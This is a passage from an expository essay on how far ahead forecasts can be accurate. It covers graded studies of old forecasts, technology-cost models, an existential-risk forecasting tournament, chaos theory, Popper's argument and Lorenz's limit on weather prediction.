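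Muehlhauser paid for a new attempt anyway. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 gradable forecasts from 16 reports written between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to farming. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead. Her team could determine the outcomes of 435.

A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The hit rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for those eleven to twenty years ahead and 36% for those more than twenty years ahead.

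Accuracy doesn't seem to fall with time here, but the rule allows bigger mistakes at longer horizons. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as correct, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. Equal hit rates therefore don't mean the distant forecasts were equally precise.

It is also unclear how far these results are above chance. Mullins calculates that random guessing would score 21%, assuming the guesser picks dates at random from a span of several decades. Muehlhauser doesn't find this comparison convincing. He also objects that the method treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. If a forecaster predicts that a country will have 10 million people in 2000, and its population peaks at 9.9 million, the forecast counts as a miss even though it was off by only 1%. He advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

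Among subjects, forecasts about population and related matters did best. 41% of them were hits, compared with 37% for technology and 19% (17 of 91) for the economy. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, which may have been a bad report or may have covered harder questions.

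An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), shared an author and the 30% rule with Mullins's study, and found that accuracy fell steeply with the horizon. Of the nine forecast features it tested, only the method and the horizon significantly affected accuracy. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, compared with 14% of those looking further. Under the same rule, Mullins's long-range technology forecasts were hits more than twice as often as that, so the choice of which old reports to grade seems to affect measured accuracy at least as much as the horizon does.

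Military forecasts appear to have done far better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade the predictions, with partial credit for those that were partly right. The average grade was 0.76.

This test was much more lenient. A technology counted if it existed by 2020 in any developed country, even as an experimental system or a tested prototype. It still counted if it arrived early, whereas under the 30% rule an event that came too soon was a miss. Many predictions were also loosely worded, so the graders had to decide what the writer had meant. But Kott and Perconti also made the test harder by removing the forecasters' caveats, which turned "possible if research succeeds" into a flat prediction.

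| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, various horizons | Date within 30% of the horizon | About 38% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on six subjects, 10 years or more | Date within 30% of the horizon | 33–36% at every horizon |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, 20–30 years | Exists somewhere by the date, with partial credit | Average grade of 0.76 |

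None of these studies counts what forecasters failed to mention, so a list that left out the most important weapon of 2020 would score no lower for it. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious weakness of their work, because a country that fails to foresee a critical technology may first encounter it in an enemy's hands.

Two studies that used different tests both found that forecasts about computing and communications were more accurate than those in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computers were already getting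 steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and forecasters could see the trend and extend it.

### Population and technology costs

Trends of this kind can be tested more strictly, because the size of a numerical forecast's error can be measured. A 1980 forecast quoted by Open Philanthropy had world population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. A forecast of no change from 1975 would have been a third too low.

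The error looks larger when compared with growth alone. The forecast overstated growth by about an eighth, predicting that population would grow by 1.77% a year when the true rate was about 1.60%. An error of that size in the growth rate adds less than 1% to the total after five years, about 1.7% after ten and 4% after twenty-five. If it continued for fifty years, the total would be about 8% too high.

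World totals are easier to forecast because errors for individual countries partly cancel out. The narrower forecasts in Mullins's collection did less well. A 1969 United Nations report on the growth of urban and rural populations made 40 forecasts that she could check, and only 17 were hits, even with the 30% allowance.

A formula describes how the error in forecasts of technology costs widens with time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 products, from milk and beer to transistors and solar panels, and studied the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. In their model, a product's cost changes each year by a steady percentage plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to its old path.

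A forecaster estimates the steady part from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. Let K be the size of a typical yearly shock, estimated from the same data and measured on a logarithmic scale. The expected squared error, in units of K², is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from accumulated shocks. Some raise the cost and others lower it, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of time. The τ²/m comes from getting the trend wrong. A forecaster who is out by one percentage point a year will be out by about ten points after ten years, and more data reduces this error. The fraction at the front accounts for K being an estimate, and it is close to 1 unless there are very few years of data. With twenty years of data, the two sources of error are equal twenty years ahead. After that, the trend error is larger, and the total error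 grows almost in proportion to time.

Here is how this works for a hypothetical product that costs 100 today, with twenty years of data, a cost falling by about 10% a year, and a K of 0.10. This K is roughly the usual amount of noise for products improving at this pace in Farmer and Lafond's data. The true cost should be within the range about two-thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Range |
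|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 81 to 101 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 to 79 |
| 10 | 37 | 24 to 55 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 to 26 |
| 25 | 8 | 4 to 18 |

By twenty-five years, the top of the range is nearly five times the bottom, which a factory owner might find too wide to be useful. But the trend forecast's advantage over assuming no change grows with time, because the trend moves the cost further than the shocks do. Assuming no change would give nearly twice the trend forecast's expected squared error at one year and about eleven times at twenty-five years.

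To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to twenty years ahead, starting from many past dates and using only the five yearly cost changes before each one. The errors fitted the predicted pattern well at different horizons, once the model allowed for one year's shock tending to carry over into the next. Only some of the products have records long enough to test the longest horizons.

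The choice of products makes the results look better than they should, though. Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 by looking at each product's whole record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. Nuclear electricity is one of the thirteen they dropped. It and solar power both appeared in the 1950s, and nobody then could have known from the cost data that solar panels would become over two thousand times cheaper while nuclear power became two or three times more expensive. For decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The formula therefore describes the error for someone who already knows that a technology is the kind that gets cheaper.

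### Whom to trust about 2100

Many long-range questions have no trend to extend and no past cases to count. One approach is to find the people who forecast the next few years most accurately and ask them about the next hundred. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, partly tested this idea. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity's survival, such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

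Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that discussion changed few minds on either side. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that they are right when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

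By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own field. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and it slightly beat assuming no change but did not beat extending the trend.

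The forecasts missed in both directions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%.

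The experts' better forecasts on AI are not a strong reason to believe them about its long-range danger, because they made larger mistakes than the superforecasters on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts more so. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to move faster, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The four AI results are also closely related, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

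The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy across the whole set of questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. We therefore can't yet use short-range records to decide whether to believe the more worried forecasters or the less worried ones.

This leaves open whether short-range skill helps with long-range questions, because the participants' accuracy differed so little that 38 answers may not be enough to tell the better forecasters from the lucky ones. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-range forecasters believe about 2100, and they could still be wrong.

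The same difficulty arises with the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war. The proliferation experts were more accurate than the others over the first twenty-five years, but the two groups' longer forecasts were nearly the same. The experts put the risk at 29% over fifty years and 40% over a hundred, while the non-experts put it at 30% and 42%. Giving the experts more weight because of their record would therefore barely change the estimate.

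*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to twenty-four months away, and describes extending track-record methods to long horizons as an open problem. The persuasion tournament will provide a longer test in 2030, when its next group of questions comes due about eight years after the forecasts were made. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

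## Why would even a perfect reasoner's forecasts get worse with time?

Even a forecaster who never made a mistake would face irreducible uncertainty, and on most subjects it would grow the further ahead she looked.

A perfect reasoner's forecast of an event one year ahead must be at least as good on average as her forecast of the same event ten years ahead, because she could always repeat the old one. It will be better only if she learns something useful in the nine years between. The seismologist in the earlier example learned nothing useful during the year, so her forecasts for early December did not improve. To explain why accuracy falls, we need to explain why useful information comes late.

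### Shocks that add up

Imagine a country that is always either a democracy or a dictatorship, with a 5% chance each year of switching from one to the other. The forecaster knows this figure and knows that the country is a democracy today, but she gets no advance warning of a switch.

Let p(h) be the chance that it is a democracy h years from now. It can be a democracy in the following year either by having been one and staying one, or by having been a dictatorship and switching:

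p(h + 1) = 0.95 × p(h) + 0.05 × (1 − p(h)) = 0.05 + 0.9 × p(h)

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

p(h + 1) − 0.5 = 0.9 × (p(h) − 0.5)

So each extra year takes away a tenth of the forecast's remaining distance from 50%. The forecast for today is 100%, which is 0.5 away, and therefore

p(h) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ʰ

Someone who states a correct probability p can expect a Brier score of p × (1 − p). Here that is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ʰ) × (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9ʰ), which simplifies to

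0.25 × (1 − 0.81ʰ)

Nobody with the same information can do better on average. The base rate in this country is 50%, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill over the base rate is 0.81ʰ.

| Years ahead | Best forecast | Best possible Brier score | Skill over the base rate | Score for "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 81% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.16 | 35% | 0.20 |
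| 10 | 67% | 0.22 | 12% | 0.33 |
| 25 | 54% | 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.46 |

She remains perfectly calibrated but loses discrimination. A genius would get the same scores as anyone else who knew the 5% figure and could do the arithmetic.

The example depends on switches coming without warning. Suppose instead that every switch came exactly two years after an unmistakable split in the army. The forecaster would then be right every time up to two years ahead. Beyond that she would have to forecast the splits, which come without warning, so her scores would follow the same curve starting two years later. Her five-year score would improve from 0.16 to 0.12, but her ten-year score only from 0.22 to 0.20. This suggests that better information about causes extends accurate forecasts by about as long as the causes take to have their effect.

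In this country the best possible score never gets worse than 0.25, because the forecaster can always predict the long-run average. Some quantities have no such average. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, shocks are permanent, so errors grow with the horizon even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. They contrast it with a model in which costs scatter around a fixed trend line and each year's shock does not carry over to the next.

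If independent, permanent shocks of typical size K arrive each year, the typical error after h years is K × √h, because the squares of independent shocks add up on average. The table shows the typical error for K = 1, along with an intermediate case in which each shock loses a fifth of its remaining size every year.

| Years ahead | Shocks vanish | Shocks fade by a fifth a year | Shocks are permanent |
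|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 10.0 |

The accuracy of a forecast a century ahead depends heavily on whether the quantity wanders randomly or tends to return to a stable level or trend, and the data often can't settle which it does. Most of Farmer and Lafond's cost records were too short for the standard statistical test to be of much use. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and they could not rule out that it was wandering randomly. Errors could also grow faster than the square root of the time ahead if each shock affected later shocks for a very long time. Farmer and Lafond had thought this highly plausible for technology, but they did not pursue it because the simpler model matched the growth of the errors well enough.

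### Small errors that grow

A shock can be fully determined by earlier conditions and still surprise the forecaster, if her measurements of those conditions were off by too little for her to notice.

In the early nineteenth century the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that could calculate the whole future because it knew every law of nature and the exact state of the world. *Predictability*, a review of the physics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, explains why knowing the laws is not enough. No measurement is exact, and as the mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out, long predictions are possible only if the laws don't magnify the initial error too quickly.

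Take two copies of a system that start a tiny distance d₀ apart. In a chaotic system the gap between them grows exponentially on average:

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth of a very small error. If λ is 0.1 per year, the gap grows by about a tenth every year. A forecast remains useful until the gap reaches the largest error the user can tolerate, D. Call that time T. Then e^(λT) = D/d₀, and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

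T = (1/λ) × ln(D/d₀)

If new instruments make the initial error ten times smaller, the logarithm rises by ln(10), or about 2.3, so the horizon T rises by 2.3/λ. When λ is 0.1 per year, T rises by 23 years. The next tenfold improvement, which may be far harder, adds another 23 years. If errors instead grew in proportion to time, as they can in a system that isn't chaotic, each tenfold improvement would multiply the horizon by ten.

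A chaotic system can still be predicted far ahead if λ is small. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) puts the growth of errors in their positions at about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the Earth's position to within 1.5 millimetres, ten thousand times better, would extend the forecast by about 40 million years.

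Astronomical solutions are reliable for only tens of millions of years, so *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) calls the search for one solution covering all time "quixotic". That limit doesn't affect plans for the next thousand years.

Astronomers have also disputed how much outside disturbances shorten this horizon. In *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, Kaib and Raymond (2024) ran 100 simulated copies of the solar system backwards in time, with starting positions that differed by at most a couple of centimetres. They measured how long it took for the shape of the Earth's orbit to differ between copies by a set amount. With only the Sun, the planets and Pluto, this took 77 million years. Adding five large asteroids cut it to 67 million, and adding passing stars as well cut it to 62 million.

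Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, reply that this model left out the Moon and the slight flattening of the Sun. With both included, more than 400 simulations showed no effect from passing stars over the past 56 million years. They put the limit of reliable calculation at about 50 million years, unless evidence from rocks can extend it. The horizon is therefore shorter in the fuller model, even though one of its supposed causes is unimportant there. Specialists disagree this much about a system with known laws and a handful of large bodies, so any estimate of how far ahead a society can be predicted should have a wide margin of error.

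Forecasters can sometimes still estimate probabilities when they can't predict an exact path. Laskar and a colleague ran 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, all compatible with present measurements. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched far enough to allow a collision with Venus or the Sun. Astronomers can therefore say that such a collision is unlikely, even though nobody can say where Mercury will be in a billion years.

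These probabilities are only as accurate as the physical laws used to calculate them. When Laskar leaves out Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory of gravity, the chance of a collision rises from 1% to 60%. The corrections change the rate at which Mercury's orbit turns by only about 8%, but this keeps it out of a dangerous resonance with Jupiter. An astronomer using Newton's theory would have been badly miscalibrated even with perfect measurements.

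The formula for T needs care outside astronomy because it assumes that errors stay small and that one average rate describes their growth. *Predictability in the large* finds that when some parts of a system change much faster than others, as in the atmosphere, the predictability time may be unrelated to the largest Lyapunov exponent. Societies also have fast and slow parts, and there is no agreed list of what to measure to find their λ. The Radical Skeptics, who think small accidents redirect history, in effect assume that λ is large.

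In some systems, differences in starting conditions could also shrink over time. If two rooms start at different temperatures and have identical thermostats, their temperatures converge, so a forecaster doesn't need to measure either exactly. Some institutions may work similarly. A ministry with settled rules may carry on much as before when its minister dies, whereas a personal dictatorship may not when its dictator dies.

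### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought history was unpredictable for a different reason. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest summarizes his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that no scientific theory of historical development can be a basis for predicting it.

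The argument depends on its claim about knowledge, which Popper supported by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could have explained in 1957 how the internet works would already have had the idea, so it would have been part of what was known in 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

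Even if the proof is right, it doesn't rule out one predictor foreseeing another's results. A teacher can often tell which theorem a pupil is about to discover. Boffetta and colleagues assume an observer outside the system to avoid self-prediction. But a whole society may have no such outside observer, and if it did, the observer's forecasts would add to the society's knowledge as soon as they were published.

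Farmer and Lafond's work suggests that the argument mostly rules out predicting the details of future knowledge, and that forecasters can still estimate probabilities for its effects. Costs fall partly because of inventions that nobody had made when the forecast began. Their method uses no information about those inventions, yet its error ranges held up well across thousands of forecasts. Using data up to 2013, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

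Popper would probably point to the difference between trends and laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that trends exist and can be useful, but held that they may change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. He also distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). He thought long-range prophecies were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. That is why astronomers can predict eclipses, and why he thought their success gave no reason to expect anyone to predict revolutions.

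This is a good argument against certainty about history, but a forecaster can give a revolution a 30% chance without claiming to know a law of history. She needs only enough regularity in past cases for her probabilities to match how often such events happen. A change in conditions could make her probabilities miscalibrated, which is a real danger at long horizons, but it wouldn't make forecasting impossible.

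Popper's argument is harder to answer when nobody has the concepts to ask the question. A forecaster in 1957 could have given a probability that sending a page of text across the Atlantic would cost a hundredth as much by 2007, but she could not have estimated how many people would use a search engine. At best she could have reserved some probability for "something not on my list", perhaps based on how often past lists had left out what mattered most. That might have kept her calibrated, but nobody would have learned from it what to prepare for.

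The problem grows with the horizon because discoveries accumulate. Most of the technology that will matter next year already exists, while much of what will matter in fifty years may not. The problem also varies by subject. Popper said that his argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and that it is compatible with testing economic theories by their predictions.

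In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre made a broader case, naming four sources of unpredictability in human life (summarised in Dallas Baptist University's teaching outline, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*). People can't predict new concepts, much as Popper argued. They can't guarantee what they will decide later. Social life resembles a game in which the players have imperfect information and take advantage of it. The fourth source is pure chance.

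Even a perfect reasoner can't fully predict people who are unpredictable on purpose. Suppose a footballer takes 60% of his penalties to the left and 40% to the right, choosing at random so that goalkeepers can't learn a pattern. The best average Brier score a forecaster can get on his kicks is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, however much data they have about him. His kick a year from now is no harder to predict than his next one. But next year's league table is harder to predict than next week's, because more such contests will have affected it by then. Rivals in war, business and politics have similar reasons to conceal their plans, so they keep causing surprises.

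Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* says MacIntyre was arguing against the belief that experts could discover laws of behaviour and use them to manage society. MacIntyre called unpredictability a "central feature of human life", but he thought some things remain predictable, including the schedules people keep, statistical regularities, and the regular workings of nature and society. He compared the best social science to proverbs, which are generally true but have exceptions that nobody can specify in advance. Such a proverb is close to a base rate, which lets a forecaster give an outcome a probability but not predict it with certainty.

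### Processes with no shortcut

Some forecasts may fail because the calculation takes too long. The formula 100 × 1.03¹⁰⁰ gives the value of a deposit of 100 after a century at 3% annual interest, so nobody has to work through the years one at a time. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many natural processes have no such formula, and that the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to go through all million. He calls these processes computationally irreducible.

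His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits on one line and involves no chance. Yet for some of these rules, there seems to be no quicker way to find the pattern at a later step than to work through every step before it.

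If simulating a process takes as long as the process itself, the forecast arrives when the event has already happened. This could limit any real forecaster, however good, even one with perfect knowledge of the starting state and the rule that governs the process. It would not limit a perfect reasoner with unlimited and instant computing power.

A forecaster can get around the limit in two ways. The first is to use a computer that takes each step faster than the world does, even if it can't skip any. Laskar's simulations covered 5 billion years in about six months. The second is to predict in less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced blocks of cells in cellular automata with single larger cells and looked for new rules describing how the larger cells behave. They found such rules for automata in each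 of Wolfram's classes, and found that irreducible processes can be predictable at this coarser level. *Prediction* (2010) notes that even rule 110, a well-known irreducible automaton, becomes relatively simple under their method.

Astronomers use a related method to save computing time. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, estimate that a computer takes about a month to follow the Sun and all eight planets for 5 billion years. Their quicker model takes a couple of hours. It averages out each planet's motion around its orbit, fixes the paths of the outer planets in advance, and follows only the slow changes in the shape and tilt of the inner orbits. It can't predict where the Earth will be on a given day, but it reproduces the chance that Mercury's orbit becomes dangerously stretched.

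Computation may not be what limits forecasts of human affairs. An automaton's starting state is known exactly, but nobody knows what every voter believes today. Even for the planets, the limit of about 50 million years comes from growing errors, and faster computers would not remove it. Israeli and Goldenfeld's result also doesn't guarantee that the coarse description will cover what a planner cares about. If a war depends on one person's decision, an average over millions of people will not reveal it.

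### What slows the loss of accuracy

The same processes leave some things predictable for a very long time. The simplest reason is inertia. The people who will be 60 in forty years are 20 now, so a forecaster can count them today and needs to estimate only deaths and migration. The number of 20-year-olds in forty years is much less certain, because none of them has been born. Railways, sewers and street plans take decades to replace, so a forecaster can learn a good deal about a city's future from what is already there.

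Conservation laws rule out some futures. *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* (2013) explains that the inner planets would in principle remain stable forever if they were alone with the Sun. Even if their orbits wandered freely, their fixed total energy and angular momentum would limit how much the orbits could change.

In the actual solar system this protection is weaker, because the inner planets can exchange energy and angular momentum with giants like Jupiter. Small errors in the inner orbits grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 5 million years, yet the orbits are statistically stable for about 5 billion years. Mogavero and his colleagues explain this by nearly conserved quantities, which change very slowly because the strongest of the interactions that cause the chaos leave them unchanged and only weak ones disturb them. A chaotic system can therefore have some features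 that are unpredictable after 50 million years and others that hold for billions.

Human affairs have few true conservation laws, but some totals are fixed. Vote shares must add up to 100%, and every debt is somebody else's asset. These rules exclude some forecasts but don't help much in choosing among the rest.

An average can stay predictable even when its parts do not. *Prediction* points out that each molecule of air in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the room contains around 10²⁵ molecules, and their average behaviour is steady. The same would hold if there were a hundred countries like the imaginary democracy, all democratic today and switching independently of one another. Each would have a 54% chance of being a democracy in 25 years, which is almost useless as a forecast for any one country. But the forecaster could say that about 54 of the hundred would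 be democracies, give or take 5. With 10,000 countries, her margin would shrink from five percentage points to half a point.

That works only if the countries are independent. Suppose they trade and copy each other's politics enough that the outcomes of any two have a correlation of 0.1. The margin for a hundred countries then grows from 5 points to about 16, and it is still about 16 with 10,000 countries. Averaging removes the luck specific to each country but not the luck they share. A pension fund can rely on averages to predict ordinary deaths, but a pandemic or a war affects many of its members at once.

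Finally, some states are hard to leave. In the two-state country, the rate of switching alone decides how long a forecaster's skill lasts.

| Chance of switching each year | Skill over the base rate falls to half after | Falls to a tenth after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 years | 11 years |
| 1% | 17 years | 57 years |
| 0.5% | 34 years | 115 years |
| 0.1% | 173 years | 575 years |

Skill lasts like this only when both states are hard to leave. Suppose a parliament has a 1% chance each year of losing its ability to pass a budget, and once it has lost it, a 40% chance each year of recovering it. In the long run it passes a budget in about 98% of years. Because of that high base rate, a forecast that it will pass one in 2060 is very likely to be right, but knowing whether it passed one this year does almost nothing to improve forecasts more than three or four years ahead.

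When a state is permanent once reached, the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. If a language has a 2% chance of dying out each year and can't be revived, it has about a 50% chance of surviving the next 34 years. Over 200 years, it has a 98% chance of dying out, and the best possible Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.02. Again, this takes no special skill, since anyone who knew the 2% figure would do as well.

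The stability of a very stable arrangement is hard to estimate. If the chance of a switch were 0.1% a year, 300 years would pass without one 74% of the time. At 0.3% a year, this would happen 41% of the time, so a 300-year record without a switch barely distinguishes the two rates. Yet a forecaster would keep half her skill for 173 years at the lower rate and only 58 years at the higher one.

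## What has weather forecasting shown about pushing the limit back?

For more than forty years, weather forecasters have extended their horizon by about one day per decade. This is probably the longest measured record of people learning to forecast further ahead, and meteorologists also have a theory of where the progress must stop.

### A day per decade

Meteorologists usually test forecasts of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up by correlating the predicted departures from the seasonal average with the actual ones. A correlation of 100% is perfect, and anything above 60% counts as useful. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that a six-day forecast was by then as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. According to ThatsMaths' *Joining Forces to Improve Weather Forecasts* (2024), today's seven-day forecasts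 are as accurate as the five-day forecasts of 2000 and the three-day forecasts of 1980. There is no clear sign of a slowdown, since forecasts gained two days in the first twenty years and two more in the next twenty-four.

Weather forecasters answer the same question every day, so their record doesn't have the changing mix of questions that made the PredictionBook results hard to interpret. Some years' weather is easier to predict than others', but that makes little difference over four decades.

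Several things produced the gain, and Bauer and colleagues find their effects hard to separate because each made the others more useful. By 2015 forecasters were using about 10 million observations a day. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, used to be clearly worse than those for the Northern. The gap nearly closed after 1999, once forecasters had learned to use satellite data fully.

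Observations have gaps and errors, so forecasters also need a way to estimate the whole atmosphere's state from them. The method behind the satellite breakthrough searches for the starting state that best fits both the latest observations and the previous forecast. It took more than ten years to develop, and the ECMWF first used it in 1997.

Weather models also improved. A model divides the air into boxes and can only approximate anything smaller than a box, such as most clouds. Smaller boxes need more computing power, which grew about tenfold every five years. Each extra day of horizon took about a decade to gain, so it came with roughly a hundred times more computing power, in addition to the other improvements.

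Forecasters also began to run around fifty forecasts from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the observations, to see how far apart they drift. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that the atmosphere is in a predictable state when the spread is narrow but not when it is wide. Some aid agencies now send food and medicine before a disaster if the chance of one passes a preset threshold, much as the treasury in the first section's example supported provinces above 20%.

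Missing information can cause much of a forecast's error. A six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 put a large atmospheric wave in the wrong place. Bauer and colleagues describe how researchers traced the mistake to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast while holding that area close to what had happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. Better measurements in the Pacific might therefore have prevented much of the error.

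### Lorenz's argument

Under the formula for ordinary chaos in the previous section, better starting data can always extend the horizon. But in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that for the atmosphere, reducing the starting error cannot extend the horizon beyond a certain point unless the error is exactly zero.

His argument begins with the fact that weather happens on many scales at once. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds a few kilometres across, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. The scales also affect one another, so an error in the eddies soon causes errors in the clouds, and later in the storm.

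Palmer gives a simple version of the arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts storm systems well for seven days, starting from perfect observations. Its errors come from whatever is too small for its boxes to show. If the forecaster halves the width of the boxes, the errors have to start at a smaller scale and take some extra time to reach the old one. But if errors at the smaller scale double twice as fast, the improvement buys only 3.5 days. The next halving buys 1.75, and so on:

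7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The table compares this with a case of ordinary chaos in which every halving buys the same 3.5 days.

| Times the boxes are halved | Horizon under ordinary chaos | Horizon under Lorenz's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 12.3 days |
| 3 | 17.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 42 days | 13.99 days |
| Without end | No limit | 14 days |

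In his 1972 talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz said that halving the error in observations of the weather's finest details would be very difficult and would extend forecasts of even the larger patterns by hours at most. His 1969 model put the limit of prediction at about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

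People often confuse this with the ordinary chaos in Lorenz's 1963 model, which has only three variables and no small scales feeding into large ones.

Whether the sum comes to a finite total depends on how much energy the small eddies have. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, go through the reasoning. Let k be the number of waves of a given size that fit into a fixed distance, so that a large k means small eddies, and let E(k) be the energy at that size. The only way to combine the two into a time is

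t ∝ 1 / √(k³ × E(k))

If E(k) falls off as k^(−5/3), the case Lorenz thought relevant to the atmosphere, then t falls off as k^(−2/3). Each halving of scale then adds 63% as much time as the one before, so the total is finite. If E(k) instead falls off as k^(−3), t is the same at every scale. Each halving then adds the same amount of time, and by this reasoning there is no limit.

The mathematics isn't settled, however. Mathematicians have proved that in a simplified two-dimensional atmosphere, a forecast can reach any length if its starting error is small enough. Leung and colleagues reconcile this with Lorenz's limit by pointing out that friction eventually smooths out the smallest eddies. Where the small eddies have enough energy, a forecaster could escape the limit only by resolving eddies so small that friction smooths them out, which they regard as practically impossible. Palmer wrote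 in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit was a strict mathematical property of the full three-dimensional equations.

### About two weeks

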